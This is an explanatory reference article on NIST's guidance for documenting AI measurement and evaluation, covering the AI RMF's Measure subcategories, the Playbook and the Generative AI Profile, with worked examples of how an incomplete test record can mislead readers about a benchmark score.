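# NIST guidance on documenting AI measurement, testing and evaluation

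## What NIST does and what a record of an AI evaluation contains

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US government's measurement and standards agency, part of the Department of Commerce. Congress created it in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. Since January 2023 it has published guidance on how organizations should measure and test AI systems and document their methods and results. How much this guidance matters depends on how precisely it specifies what to document and whether anyone has to follow it.

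NIST's overview *SI measurement and evaluation* traces the agency's AI testing to the late 1960s, when its staff measured automated fingerprint identification systems. They have since run hundreds of evaluations covering thousands of systems, mostly for accuracy and robustness (whether performance holds up under noisy or unfamiliar inputs). The "SI" in the title stands for "super intelligence". President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to use that term instead of "AI", according to Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). This reference uses CAISI throughout.

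NIST describes itself as a "non-regulatory" agency in its *General Information*, and it does not enforce standards, according to *NIST*, an overview from IEEE, the engineers' professional association. It has no general power to fine AI developers for documenting tests badly or to demand their test results.

Congress kept to that arrangement when it gave NIST its AI mandate in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The section, now in *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* of the U.S. Code, gave the agency two years from January 1, 2021 to work with companies and other public bodies on "a voluntary risk management framework" for trustworthy AI. Congress also barred NIST from using the framework to require particular technology products or services. NIST released the resulting AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023.

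In the same section, Congress ordered NIST to develop best practices for documenting the datasets that developers use to train AI, and listed what a description should cover: the origins of the data, the intent behind it, its authorized uses, and which populations it includes or leaves out. Congress permitted NIST to give guidance on documenting tests but did not require it, writing that NIST's director "may" support best practices for model documentation, including testing processes and results. It did not list what the record of a test should contain.

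### Test, evaluation, verification and validation

NIST uses the term "test, evaluation, verification and validation" (TEVV) for the work of producing evidence about an AI system. NIST's *Outline* (2025), a plan for a future standard on TEVV, treats evaluation as the general category rather than as one of four sequential steps. Verification and validation are evaluations with particular goals, and testing is one of many evaluation methods.

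Evaluation means using a defined and documented method to determine whether, or how far, a system meets a set of criteria. For example, a company evaluates software vendors when it compares them to find the best one for its needs. It may use numbers, interviews with staff, or both.

Verification checks a system against its specification. A client gives a supplier written requirements, the supplier builds the system, and someone then confirms that the system meets the requirements.

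Validation checks whether a system suits its intended use. The client from the last example validates the product by finding out whether it meets the needs of the business. A system can pass verification and still fail validation if the specification was wrong. For example, a translation tool might handle formal letters exactly as specified, but the customer's staff mostly write chat messages. Validation therefore requires knowledge of the user and the setting, and NIST points out that a model's developer is unlikely to know how resellers and end users will apply it.

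Testing, the strictest of the four terms, means determining one or more measurable characteristics by a procedure specific enough for someone to repeat. In NIST's example, a system receives inputs from a specified dataset and is scored on how many expected answers it gives. Sending a system many queries at once to see how it performs under load is also testing.

These definitions are not settled. When NIST released *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft method for designing assessments, it listed the definitions of the four terms first among the points on which it wanted comments. A glossary in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation* (2021) defines evaluation more narrowly, as a "formally defined, fully contained set of experiments" together with its data, methods, results and analysis. Staff interviews about competing vendors could count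 as an evaluation under the 2025 wording but probably not under the 2021 wording. A firm that promises to document "all evaluations" would therefore have to keep different records depending on which definition it meant.

### Frameworks, profiles, guidelines, drafts and standards

The weight of a sentence about documentation also depends on the kind of document it appears in.

A framework, in NIST's usage, is a broad catalog of things an organization should achieve. NIST's *Appendix D* lists the attributes the agency wanted the AI RMF to have, including being "outcome-focused and non-prescriptive". This design leaves out detail, so a framework can call for documented test results but let each organization decide what a documented result looks like. NIST also intends its frameworks to change, and it is revising the AI RMF.

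A profile applies a framework to a particular setting. It may cover one industry, such as lending, or one technology used across industries, such as large language models. It may also compare an organization's current practice with its target. NIST writes profiles and encourages others to write their own.

A guideline is closer to instructions. The 2021 glossary defines "guides" as documents that describe NIST's proposed approach to doing something, and reserves "best practices" for approaches that a community generally accepts. But a document with "best practices" in its title may be proposing a practice that few people follow yet.

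Any of these can first appear as a public draft, which NIST has released for comment but not finalized. In a document number, "ipd" marks an initial public draft and "2pd" a second one. The 60-day comment period for the TEVV-Athlon draft ended on October 6, 2026. A draft on attacks against machine-learning systems, which NIST (2026) announced on November 9, is open for comment until December 18. NIST can rewrite or drop any passage before the final version, so a developer who claims to follow a draft should name the version.

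A formal standard comes from a standards body, whose members agree on the text by consensus. NIST takes part in that process but does not control it. In its current pilot project, NIST uses public input to write "zero drafts", preliminary texts that it offers to standards bodies as starting points. It plans to offer its TEVV draft through the committee that represents the United States in the international subcommittee on AI standards. If the subcommittee takes up the text, NIST expects to have no more influence over the outcome than a typical contributor. The resulting standard would still be a "voluntary consensus standard", but an assessor could check whether a system conforms to it, which is much harder to do with a catalog of broad outcomes.

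These documents, like other NIST guidance, are binding only when a law, an order or a contract adopts them. A bill that Representative Lieu introduced in 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *To require Federal agencies to use the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2026), would have little effect if the framework already bound agencies. Another House bill, which the Science Committee advanced in June 2026, would put CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Giving CAISI a legal footing would not by itself make its advice compulsory.

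An executive order does not necessarily compel anyone either. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, President Trump's June 2026 order on the most capable AI models set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to them, and it rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance. Whether an instrument that mentions NIST's work compels anyone depends on its terms.

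### What a score of 75% leaves out

Suppose a firm reports that its language model, a system that produces text in response to text, scored 75% on a 100-question test. The test is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks. Each question is an item, and each attempt at an item is a trial. In NIST's vocabulary, the firm has done testing, but it has not shown verification, because it mentions no specification, or validation, because it mentions no use for the model.

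The firm's sentence does not contain enough information to identify a measurement. The 2021 glossary defines a measurement as the application of a given metric to a given AI system by a given method, where a metric is roughly a rule that turns the system's outputs into numbers. The firm has not identified the system, the metric or the method, so another laboratory would not know how to repeat the test, and a customer could not tell whether 75% is impressive or poor.

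The following eight points form the record checklist and would supply what is missing. The numbers in them are invented to show how much each omission can change what the score means.

1. Exact system and version. Developers can update a model without changing its product name, so the model that scored 75% in March may not be the one that customers use in June. It also matters whether the firm tested the bare model or the finished product, with its filters and standing instructions.

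2. Test items and their source. A hundred primary-school sums and a hundred questions from a medical licensing exam can both produce a 75%. The format matters too: blind guessing earns about 25% on questions with four options and about 50% on yes-or-no questions. NIST often builds deliberately naive systems for its own evaluations, partly to put scores in this kind of context.

3. Prompts and tools. The prompt is the text that the model receives, including any instructions and worked examples around the question. A model with a calculator is taking a different arithmetic test from a model without one. A model with web search may simply find the answer key.

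4. Sampling settings and number of trials. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and the tester can set how much randomness to allow. The same item can therefore get a right answer on one trial and a wrong one on the next. Suppose the firm allowed five trials per item and gave credit if any of them succeeded. If the model has the same chance *p* of success on every trial, and the trials are independent, it earns credit on an item with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵. That comes to 75% when *p* is only about 24%. A customer who asks each question once would see a model that is usually wrong.

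5. Grading method. The grader may be a person, another model or a program that compares each answer with a key. A program that looks for "1/2" will reject "0.5". If it wrongly rejected eight answers in this way, and made no other mistakes, the model really got 83 questions right.

6. Results with uncertainty. If the 100 items are a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions, the standard error of the score is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 100), or about 4.3 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends about 8.5 points either way, from 66.5% to 83.5%. A rival model that scored 80% on another such sample might be no better.

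7. Known limits, including overlap with training data. A model may have seen some of the items, with their answers, while it was learning. Say that it had seen 40 of the 100 and got all of those right. It then answered 35 of the other 60 correctly, which is 58%, and that is the better guide to how it handles new questions. The limits also include the distance between the test and real use. NIST cautions that a system which appears to work well in one evaluation may perform differently once people interact with it in other ways.

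8. Who tested and when. A developer has a stake in its own score, and an outside laboratory may have had less access to the system. The date matters because, as NIST notes, evaluation results are generally time-bound: the conditions around a system change, and some systems keep changing themselves.

A laboratory needs the first five points to repeat the test. The last three mainly help a reader decide how much weight to give the result. The division is rough, because a reader also needs, for instance, some idea of the questions to judge a score.

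The checklist is this reference's own, and NIST has not endorsed it. It overlaps with NIST's 2021 definition of an evaluation, which includes data, metrics, measurement methods, system descriptions, results and analysis, but does not separately list the number of trials, overlap with training data, or the identity of the tester. Other bodies are also drawing up guidance. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that an international network of government AI institutes, whose members include the United States, completed its first best-practice document on AI evaluation in July 2026.

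Another author might reasonably split or merge some of the points, and not every evaluation produces a percentage. The checklist also measures only how complete a record is. A firm could fill in all eight points for a test with the wrong questions, though the record would at least let an outsider see the problem.

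## The AI Risk Management Framework and its Measure function, 2021 to 2023

NIST wrote the AI RMF over about 18 months, after Congress told it to produce a voluntary framework. It issued a formal request for information, held three workshops, and took public comments on a concept paper and two drafts, according to NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023). The concept paper appeared in December 2021, the first draft in March 2022, and the second draft, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), that August. NIST asked commenters whether the first draft had the right level of detail for various uses and was flexible enough to last as the technology changed, according to the law firm Covington's *NIST Releases Draft AI Risk Management Framework for Public Comment* (2022).

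NIST released version 1.0 of the AI Risk Management Framework on January 26, 2023. The Playbook, its online companion, came out the same day, according to Jones Day's *U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology Releases AI Risk Management Framework* (2023). The 2023 wording is still current, although NIST is revising it on White House instructions.

The framework has four functions. Under Govern, an organization sets its policies and assigns responsibility. Under Map, it works out what an AI system is for and what risks it poses. Under Measure, it tests the system and tracks those risks, and under Manage, it decides what to do about them. NIST divides each function into categories and each category into numbered subcategories, which describe outcomes rather than tasks. For example, Measure 2.1 in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) reads "Test sets, metrics, and details about the tools used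 during TEVV are documented." It does not specify who writes the documentation or who reads it.

### The four categories of Measure

Measure has 22 subcategories. Fourteen contain the word "documented", and a fifteenth, Measure 3.1, has "documentation".

| Category | Subject | Subcategories | Those that mention documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure 1 | Choosing methods and metrics | 3 | 1.1 |
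| Measure 2 | Evaluating the system for reliability, safety, security, privacy, fairness and other characteristics | 13 | 2.1, 2.3, 2.5, and 2.7 to 2.13 |
| Measure 3 | Tracking risks over time | 3 | 3.1 |
| Measure 4 | Checking measurements with users, experts and affected communities | 3 | 4.1, 4.2, 4.3 |

The oddest omission is in Measure 2.6, on safety, which does not mention documenting the evidence, although Measure 2.12, on environmental impact, does mention documentation. An organization that meets Measure 2.6 regularly evaluates its system for safety risks and demonstrates that the system is safe. Demonstrating safety would be hard without some kind of record, so the difference may be an accident of drafting.

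Counting how often "documented" appears also makes Measure look more demanding than it is, because the word applies to different things in different places. Only Measure 2.11, on fairness and bias, and Measure 4.2, on how a system performs in use, state that "results" are documented. An organization documents limitations under 2.5 and approaches under 4.1. Under 2.3 it documents "measures", which could mean the methods or the numbers.

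NIST recommends more in the chapters around these subcategories than in the subcategories themselves. In its passage on accuracy, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) states that developers should always pair accuracy measurements with clearly defined, realistic test sets and details about the test methodology, and include these in the documentation. In the introduction to Measure, it adds that testing should come with "associated measures of uncertainty" and "formalized reporting and documentation of results". None of the 22 subcategories mentions uncertainty, so a compliance team that works through them in a spreadsheet, a natural way to use such a list, would miss the recommendation to measure it.

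The Playbook's page for this function, NIST's *Measure*, gives more detail. For each subcategory, it provides background, suggests actions, and lists questions under the heading "Organizations can document the following". NIST tells users that the Playbook is not a checklist and that they may borrow as many or as few of its suggestions as they like. The word "can" in the heading also suggests that this documentation is optional. In a later draft on another subject, NIST defines "can" as a statement of what is possible, which is "not normative", and reserves "should" for recommendations. That definition does not formally apply to the Playbook, but the ordinary meaning of "can" is much the same.

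### The subcategories that matter most for records

Under Measure 1.1, an organization chooses metrics for the risks it identified under Map, starting with the most significant, and documents the risks it will not or cannot measure. Documenting the unmeasured risks helps outsiders because a list of completed tests does not show what was left out. For example, a bank that tests its customer-service chatbot for accuracy but not for leaks of account details should record that gap.

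The Playbook suggests that the organization also justify each gap and document how it chose its metrics, including any it considered but did not use. That would make it harder for a firm to try five metrics and report only the most flattering. Documenting gaps depends on Map, which is a weakness because the bank cannot document a gap for leaks if nobody there thought of them.

Measure 1.3 is met when internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system "and/or" independent assessors are involved in regular assessments. A firm can therefore rely entirely on its own staff, and "involved" could mean running the tests or sitting in on a meeting. The subcategory does not mention documentation, so a firm could meet it without recording who the assessors were or who paid them.

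NIST writes in the framework that independent review can reduce internal biases and conflicts of interest, and that the people who verify and validate a system should ideally not be the people who test and evaluate it. The Playbook suggests using separate testing teams and checking whether testers have the independence, resources and incentives to find problems. Testers whose bonuses depend on the launch date, for example, may have less incentive to report problems that could delay it.

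Under Measure 2.3, which is close to validation, an organization measures performance quantitatively or qualitatively and demonstrates it for conditions "similar to" those of actual use. NIST does not define how similar they must be. The Playbook's most useful addition is its suggestion to document how the test setting differs from the real one. For the translation tool in the earlier example, one sentence would be enough to record that the test used formal letters while the customer's staff mostly write chat messages. A reader could then give the score less weight, even if the firm never ran a better test.

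Under Measure 2.5, the organization demonstrates that the system is valid and reliable, and documents the limits on generalizing beyond the conditions under which it developed the technology. Following an international standard, NIST defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions.

The Playbook divides validity into narrower types. Construct validity means that a test measures the concept it claims to measure. This is a serious problem for a system that scores job applicants on "hireability". Internal validity means that no other factor explains the result. External validity means that the result holds beyond the training conditions. NIST suggests that organizations document how they measure each type.

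The Playbook also addresses uncertainty under 2.5, where it suggests that organizations "assess and document system variance". The standard approaches it lists are confidence intervals, standard deviation, standard error, bootstrapping (recalculating a score on many random resamples of the data) and cross-validation (repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest). These can measure different things. Suppose a model always gets 70 of 100 questions right, always misses 20, and has an even chance on each of the other 10. Its average score is 75%. If the firm reruns the same 100 questions many times, the standard deviation of the score is √(10 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 1.6 percentage points. The standard error from the earlier example, for questions sampled from a larger pool, is about 4.3 points. Either number would count as documented variance, but the smaller one measures only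 how much the score varies when those particular questions are rerun. A customer who mistook it for the larger one would trust the result too much.

Measure 2.9 covers explaining, validating and documenting the model, and interpreting its output in context. The Playbook's guidance on this measure is the closest it comes to a list of fields to document. It suggests documenting the model type, data features, training algorithms, proposed uses, decision thresholds, training data, evaluation data and ethical considerations, and reporting error rates for different demographic groups. The list omits the model's version and the test date, so even a thorough description could leave a reader unsure whether the firm tested the version now on sale.

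Under Measure 2.13, the organization evaluates whether its TEVV metrics and processes work, and documents the result. NIST explains in the Playbook that this is needed because metrics can be oversimplified or gamed, and can reflect factors unrelated to their target. NIST suggests reviewing whether the metrics help people find and remove errors, whether they are useful, and whether users and affected communities accept them.

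A review under Measure 2.13 could catch faults like the one in the grading program, which rejected "0.5" because its answer key had "1/2". Reading the firm's 25 answers marked wrong by hand, which might take an hour, would have revealed the eight that were right. But NIST does not specify how often to do such a review or how many graded answers to inspect. A firm could also meet the wording by recording that its staff found the metrics satisfactory.

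An organization that followed all the Playbook's suggestions on these subcategories would produce a good record. It would also need to consult Map 2.3, outside the Measure function, which covers documentation of experimental design and data selection. Few organizations are likely to do all of this. NIST lets users select categories and subcategories according to their resources, so a firm can use the AI RMF without using Measure 2.1.

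### The shortest record under Measure 2.1

Measure 2.1 is the subcategory most directly about recording a test, but the Playbook adds little to it. The Playbook mainly suggests using existing industry practices, such as data sheets and model cards, for documenting "all possible aspects of measurements". A data sheet accompanies a dataset and describes why and how its creators collected it, what it contains, and which uses suit it. A model card is a short document that accompanies a trained model and describes its intended uses, how its developers evaluated it, and how well it performed, often for different groups of people.

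NIST's other suggestions are to assess regularly whether the documentation tools work and to update them as needed. It then lists two questions that organizations "can" document. The first is how often the system should be checked to see whether it is still accurate, unbiased and explainable, and what those checks are. The second is "to what extent" the organization has documented the system's development, testing methodology, metrics and performance outcomes.

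For Measure 2.1, NIST doesn't specify the record's fields, format, retention period or recipient. An engineer could keep the record in a private folder and delete it a month later. NIST offers a somewhat longer list of documentation topics under Govern. SafeAI Pro, a third-party guide, lists topics that include training data, algorithmic methodology, and testing and validation results. The organization still decides what to write under each topic.

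Take the firm whose language model scored 75% on a 100-question test. The following record would arguably satisfy Measure 2.1:

> Test set: General Knowledge 100.
> Metric: percentage of questions answered correctly.
> Tool: in-house scoring script.

The record does not include the 75% score. A metric is only the scoring rule, so a firm can document the metric without documenting the score. The table compares the record with the record checklist and gives the nearest equivalent elsewhere in Measure or the Playbook.

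| Checklist point | In the three-line record | Nearest equivalent elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Exact system and version | Missing | Playbook on 2.9: model type and training details, but no version |
| Test items and their source | Name only | Playbook on 2.9: evaluation data and the origins of data |
| Prompts and tools | Missing | No direct equivalent |
| Sampling settings and number of trials | Missing | Playbook on 2.5: system variance |
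| Grading method | A script, with no description of how it works | 2.13: whether metrics and processes work |
| Results with uncertainty | Missing | Playbook on 2.5: confidence intervals and standard errors |
| Known limits, including overlap with training data | Missing | 2.5: limits on generalizing; Playbook on 1.1: how developers split data between training and testing |
| Who tested and when | Missing | 1.3: who takes part in assessments |

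The "tools" in Measure 2.1 are the tester's tools, such as scoring software. A firm that reads 2.1 literally could therefore leave out any calculator or web search the model used to answer the questions.

The firm could defensibly claim that its three-line record meets the framework, though the record is probably not what NIST had in mind. In the Playbook, NIST explains that documentation "enables repeatability and consistency", and nobody could repeat the firm's test from this record. A stricter reader could therefore object that three lines are not "details". But NIST describes the TEVV processes that an organization should have in place after completing Measure as "objective, repeatable, or scalable", and the "or" leaves room for a process that is not repeatable. The framework also does not provide for anyone to settle the question.

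The timing explains some of the gaps. Many of the Playbook's examples, such as false positive rates, decision thresholds and decision trees, fit classifiers, which sort inputs into categories such as "spam" and "not spam". A typical classifier needs no written prompt and gives the same answer every time it receives the same input, so a record of prompts and trials would add little. Both are essential for a language model, and NIST covered generative AI separately in a later profile. The timing is a weaker explanation for the missing version and date, because classifiers have those too.

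### Flexible or prescriptive wording

NIST deliberately used general wording. The framework lists among its design goals a text "universally applicable to any AI technology", and Nextgov's *NIST Debuts Long-Anticipated AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) described it as aiming to cover every sector. Writing one form for a hospital's scan reader, a lender's credit model and a chatbot is difficult. For example, "number of trials per item" is vital for the chatbot but close to meaningless for a credit model that always returns the same score for the same applicant. Some industries also have their own documentation rules, which NIST tells organizations to follow, and a second compulsory form could duplicate or contradict them.

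Another reason for caution is what NIST calls the "current lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods" for risk and trustworthiness. If NIST had fixed the fields of a test record in January 2023, it might well have based them on the classifiers in its own examples. Developers testing chatbots over the next few years would then have had to report decision thresholds and would have had no field for the prompt.

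In its comments on the second draft, ITI, a trade association for technology companies, told NIST that it was pleased with the framework's direction and expected organizations around the world to find it useful. This general endorsement did not address what a test record should contain, and ITI's members would bear the cost of complying with stricter wording.

The main critic was the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington. *Feedback of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2022), on the same draft, supported much of the text, including its recommendations for impact assessments and regular evaluations of accuracy and bias. But EPIC argued that companies could ignore the framework, or falsely claim to follow it, without consequences. It singled out Measure, because it saw the evaluation procedures as internal steps with no outside review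 and no duty to disclose anything. It also warned that false claims would erode public trust in both NIST and the framework.

EPIC also disputed the idea that general wording is easier on small organizations. NIST had removed specific examples from the draft and replaced them with external resources. EPIC argued that a large company could afford to work out what the framework meant, but a small company without in-house experts would have to pay consultants or else wrongly claim compliance because it did not know it was falling short. This seems right about test records, since a firm without a measurement team may not realize that it should report the number of trials.

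Others also wanted more detail. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, asked for common terms, a clear definition of harm and specific examples in its *Response to NIST on Draft Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management Framework*. After the framework's release, EPIC was still urging NIST to pursue "more robust and actionable standards" for transparency and accountability. CDT (2024), a digital rights group, asked NIST to ensure that evaluation methods and metrics were rigorous.

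EPIC staff members Winters and Fergusson (2023) later sorted well over 100 of the Playbook's suggested actions for Measure under four recommendations in *Framing the Risk Management Framework*. The first recommendation is to identify and document testing procedures and metrics for trustworthiness and significant risks. They presented the suggestions as actionable instructions and did not criticize their generality. Many of the suggestions describe concrete tasks, such as stress-testing a system beyond its known limits or comparing its performance before and after release. But the sorted list does not provide a format for documentation, so someone who followed the first recommendation would know to document procedures and metrics but would still have to decide what an entry should look like.

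This is a practical problem for anyone comparing products. Suppose firm A reports 75% on the 100-question test and firm B reports 70%. Both document the test set, the scoring script and the metric, "percentage correct", and both claim to follow Measure 2.1. But firm A gave its model five trials per question and counted any success, while firm B allowed only one trial. On the assumptions of the earlier example, A's model succeeds on only about 24% of single attempts, so B's model is nearly three times as likely to be right when asked once. A customer who sees only the two records would pick the wrong product. Whether A's record is incomplete depends on whether "metric" includes the five-trial rule, and A could reasonably say that nobody told it that it does.

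A defender of NIST could reply that these criticisms hold the framework to a standard it was never meant to meet. The first draft described it as neither a checklist nor "a compliance mechanism to be used in isolation", a passage that BSA, a software trade association, quoted in its comments. EPIC, by contrast, expected the final text to be "a static and reliable standard", although NIST intended a living document. EPIC also proposed that NIST write penalties into the framework, which was unrealistic because NIST is not a regulator. Differences between organizations' records hardly matter if they use the AI RMF only to organize their own thinking, but they matter a great deal if a customer, a regulator or a court treats "we follow the AI RMF" as evidence that a system works.

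There was little evidence about which wording would produce better records. NIST wrote in 2023 that it would evaluate the framework's effectiveness in the future, and encouraged users to judge whether the framework had improved their risk management.

The argument for flexibility is a good reason not to ask every organization for prompts and sampling settings, because many AI systems have neither. But every test has a system version, a date, a tester and a result, so the argument does not justify leaving those out. NIST could have listed all four in Measure 2.1 without favoring any sector or technology, and a small firm could have filled them in within minutes.

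## The Generative AI Profile, 2023 to 2024

In July 2024, exactly 18 months after releasing the AI RMF, NIST extended it to generative AI, which produces content such as text and images. President Biden had instructed it to do so in Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), which called for "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations" of AI systems. The order gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, 270 days from October 30, 2023 to produce several pieces of guidance.

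NIST had to write a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI and another to its guidance on secure software. It also had to start an initiative to create guidance and benchmarks for evaluating AI capabilities, especially those that could cause harm in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. Finally, it had to write guidelines for red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make a system fail or misbehave.

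These instructions bound government officials. The order required NIST to write the companion but is now defunct, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents. The companion is voluntary for developers, although Texas later gave it a role in a legal defense.

NIST asked the public for information in December 2023 and took comments on a draft of the profile until June 2, 2024, according to its Federal Register notice (NIST, 2024). A public working group of more than 2,500 members helped develop the text, according to JD Supra's *The NIST Hops on the AI Bandwagon*. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools* dates the draft to April 29 and the final version to July 26, the last day of Biden's deadline. After the comment period closed, NIST had less than eight weeks to deal with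 the comments.

### Twelve risks and 212 suggested actions

The final text, NIST AI 600-1, is titled *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024). It opens with 12 risks that generative AI creates or worsens, and NIST suggests one way to sort them by cause.

Some of the risks in the profile are malfunctions: confabulation (confident false statements), dangerous or hateful content, bias and overly uniform output, and untraceable third-party components. Others come from how people use a system, including help with weapons of mass destruction, abusive imagery, disinformation, hacking, and "human-AI configuration" problems such as relying too much on a chatbot. Environmental damage and intellectual property infringement are risks to society at large, and data privacy risks fall into all three groups. NIST included only risks for which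 it saw existing evidence, and left out speculative ones from more advanced systems.

Most of the profile consists of tables of suggested actions, which NIST groups by AI RMF subcategory. Of the 212 actions, 72 belong to the Measure function and cover 16 of its 22 subcategories.

Measure 2.1, on recording tests, is one of the six without any actions. NIST says it concentrated on the four topics its working group discussed (governance, content provenance, pre-deployment testing and incident disclosure) and may add subcategories later. The omission is odd, since pre-deployment testing was one of the four. The AI RMF and the Playbook still apply to generative AI, so a chatbot developer who wants NIST's advice on Measure 2.1 has to rely on the Playbook's two questions and its pointer to model cards. Miller (2024), in *NIST Unveils Draft Guidance Reports Following Biden's AI Executive Order*,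 called the April drafts "substantial but incremental", a description that also fits the final profile.

Each action has a code. In MS-2.8-002, "MS" stands for Measure, "2.8" is the subcategory on transparency and accountability, and "002" marks the second action under it. The whole action reads "Document the instructions given to data annotators or AI red-teamers." NIST tags it with the risk of human-AI configuration. NIST also lists the kinds of work involved in the subcategory as a whole, including deployment, impact assessment and TEVV.

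Suppose the bank from the earlier example hires 20 people to red-team its customer-service chatbot for an afternoon. The bank first decides whether the action applies to it, because NIST leaves that to each organization. Its staff then save the brief given to the 20 people, which covers what to attempt, which tools they could use, and what counted as a failure. Nobody makes the chatbot leak account details. If the brief told everyone to provoke offensive replies, this result is almost worthless as evidence about leaks, but people would need to see the brief to know that.

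Annotators are people who label data, for instance by marking a model's answers right or wrong. They might mark 75 of 100 answers right if told to accept any answer whose main point is correct, but only 60 if told to reject any answer that contains a false statement. Either score could be reported honestly, but a customer would need to read the instructions to choose between them.

NIST does not specify how long to keep the instructions or whether to store them with the results, so the bank could file the two in different departments.

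### The actions on test records

Fifteen of the 72 Measure actions, about 21%, involve documenting or recording something. Seven of these, about 10% of the Measure actions, concern the record of a test. The remaining eight mainly concern other matters, such as environmental impacts or occasions when staff overrode the system.

| Action | What the firm documents |
|---|---|
| MS-1.1-009 | Risks it cannot measure quantitatively, and why |
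| MS-2.8-002 | Instructions to annotators or red-teamers |
| MS-2.9-002 | Details of the model, including its architecture, training methods and evaluation data |
| MS-2.11-001 | Assumptions and limits of benchmarks, including overlap with training data |
| MS-2.11-004 | Sources of bias in training and test data |
| MS-2.13-001 | Bias or statistical variance in metrics or in human feedback |
| MS-4.2-005 | How the results of public feedback exercises affected design, release and other decisions |

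The line between seven and eight is debatable. MS-2.9-001, on documenting the results of techniques that explain a model's output, could also count.

MS-2.11-001 is the most useful of the seven for anyone reading a benchmark score. A firm following it documents "any actual or possible" overlap between the test items and the training data. The word "possible" matters because many firms build products on another company's model and cannot inspect its training data. Such a firm could still record that the test questions and answers had been online for years before the model's release.

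In MS-2.13-001, the most technical action, NIST suggests that firms build "measurement error models" to show that each metric captures the intended concept, and it gives hateful content as an example of a concept that needs expert help. A program might flag 5% of a chatbot's replies as hateful. Human reviewers might then check a sample and find that the program catches 80% of the hateful replies but also flags 2% of the harmless ones. If *t* is the true share of hateful replies, then 0.8*t* + 0.02(1 − *t*) = 0.05, which makes *t* about 3.8%. The uncorrected score therefore overstates the problem by almost a third. NIST wants experts involved because the correction depends on the reviewers' own idea of what is hateful.

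A firm that follows MS-4.2-005 documents what it did with its test findings, such as delaying a release. Under a related action, MS-2.3-003, the firm shares test results with the people who can approve a release. These people can be inside the firm, but Measure 2.1 does not specify any recipient.

NIST gives less help with recording how a system's test results compare with its performance in use. It advises firms not to extrapolate from "narrow, non-systematic, and anecdotal assessments" (MS-2.5-001) and to evaluate systems in real-world scenarios (MS-4.2-002). It also suggests having people check a sample of real traffic for denigrating content (MS-2.11-002). None of these three actions includes recording the gap between test scores and later results. The closest is MS-2.11-001, under which firms document a benchmark's limits relative to the setting where people will use the system.

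The actions on human subjects under Measure 2.2 protect the participants more than they describe the study. Firms let people withdraw or revoke consent for the use of their data, and use techniques such as anonymization to protect their identities. The other two actions under 2.2 cover content provenance, which is where a piece of content came from and how people have altered it. No action under 2.2 covers recording how many people took part or how the firm recruited them. Without those details, a reader cannot judge whether the participants resembled the eventual users.

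The profile covers content provenance far more than test records. The word "provenance" appears in 17 of its 72 Measure actions. In April 2024, NIST also announced NIST GenAI, a program of challenge problems meant partly to help people tell whether a human or an AI produced a text, image, video or recording, according to Hogan Lovells' *US National Institute of Standards and Technology issues draft guidance on AI*.

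The provenance actions include some of the most precise measurement advice in the profile. For methods such as watermarks, which hide a signal in AI-generated content, the profile advises firms to evaluate the rates of false positives, false negatives, true positives and true negatives (MS-2.7-005). Deciding whether a picture carries a watermark is a yes-or-no classification, so NIST could ask for established measures. It names no comparable set of measures for the quality of a chatbot's answers.

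### Why a good test result may not carry over to real use

NIST writes in Appendix A that existing methods of testing generative AI before release may be inadequate, unsystematic or mismatched to the setting where people will use the system.

In the profile, NIST warns that anecdotal tests, such as trying a model on video games, intelligence tests or professional licensing exams, do not guarantee that a system is valid or reliable in the same field. A licensing exam can be short because people who pass it usually have skills it does not test, such as noticing that a patient has left something out. A model that passes may lack those skills. NIST adds that "jailbreaking" tests, in which testers write prompts to get around a system's restrictions, may not systematically assess validity or reliability either.

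Benchmarks are more systematic, but NIST cautions that laboratory results may not extend to real conditions. It expects generative AI to widen this gap because people use these systems in very different ways and rewording a prompt can change the answer. A score on well-written exam questions is weak evidence of how a system will respond to customers who misspell words and leave out context. Some harms, such as effects on politics or the labor market, build up over years and across many systems, and NIST writes that current methods cannot estimate them precisely.

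NIST proposes "structured public feedback" as a way to check and calibrate conventional tests. It describes three kinds:

- Participatory engagement includes focus groups, small user studies and surveys. It is often less structured than the other two, and more common early in development.
- Field testing puts people in a setting that simulates real use, and examines how they interpret the output and what they do next. With large groups, it can estimate how likely a problem is.
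- Red-teaming looks for flaws. The testers can be members of the public, specialists, or a mix of the two, with experts checking or modifying prompts that the public wrote. An AI system can also work with human testers, which can cost less than using people alone and may bring out different harms.

NIST notes that the quality of red-teaming depends on the testers' background and expertise, and that the results need further analysis before an organization uses them in decisions. The number of attempts also matters. If every attempt has the same independent chance of causing a leak, and 300 attempts cause none, the 95% upper limit on that chance is about 1%. With only 30 attempts, it is about 9.5%. A report that the red team found no leaks could describe either exercise, and none of the 212 actions includes recording the number of attempts.

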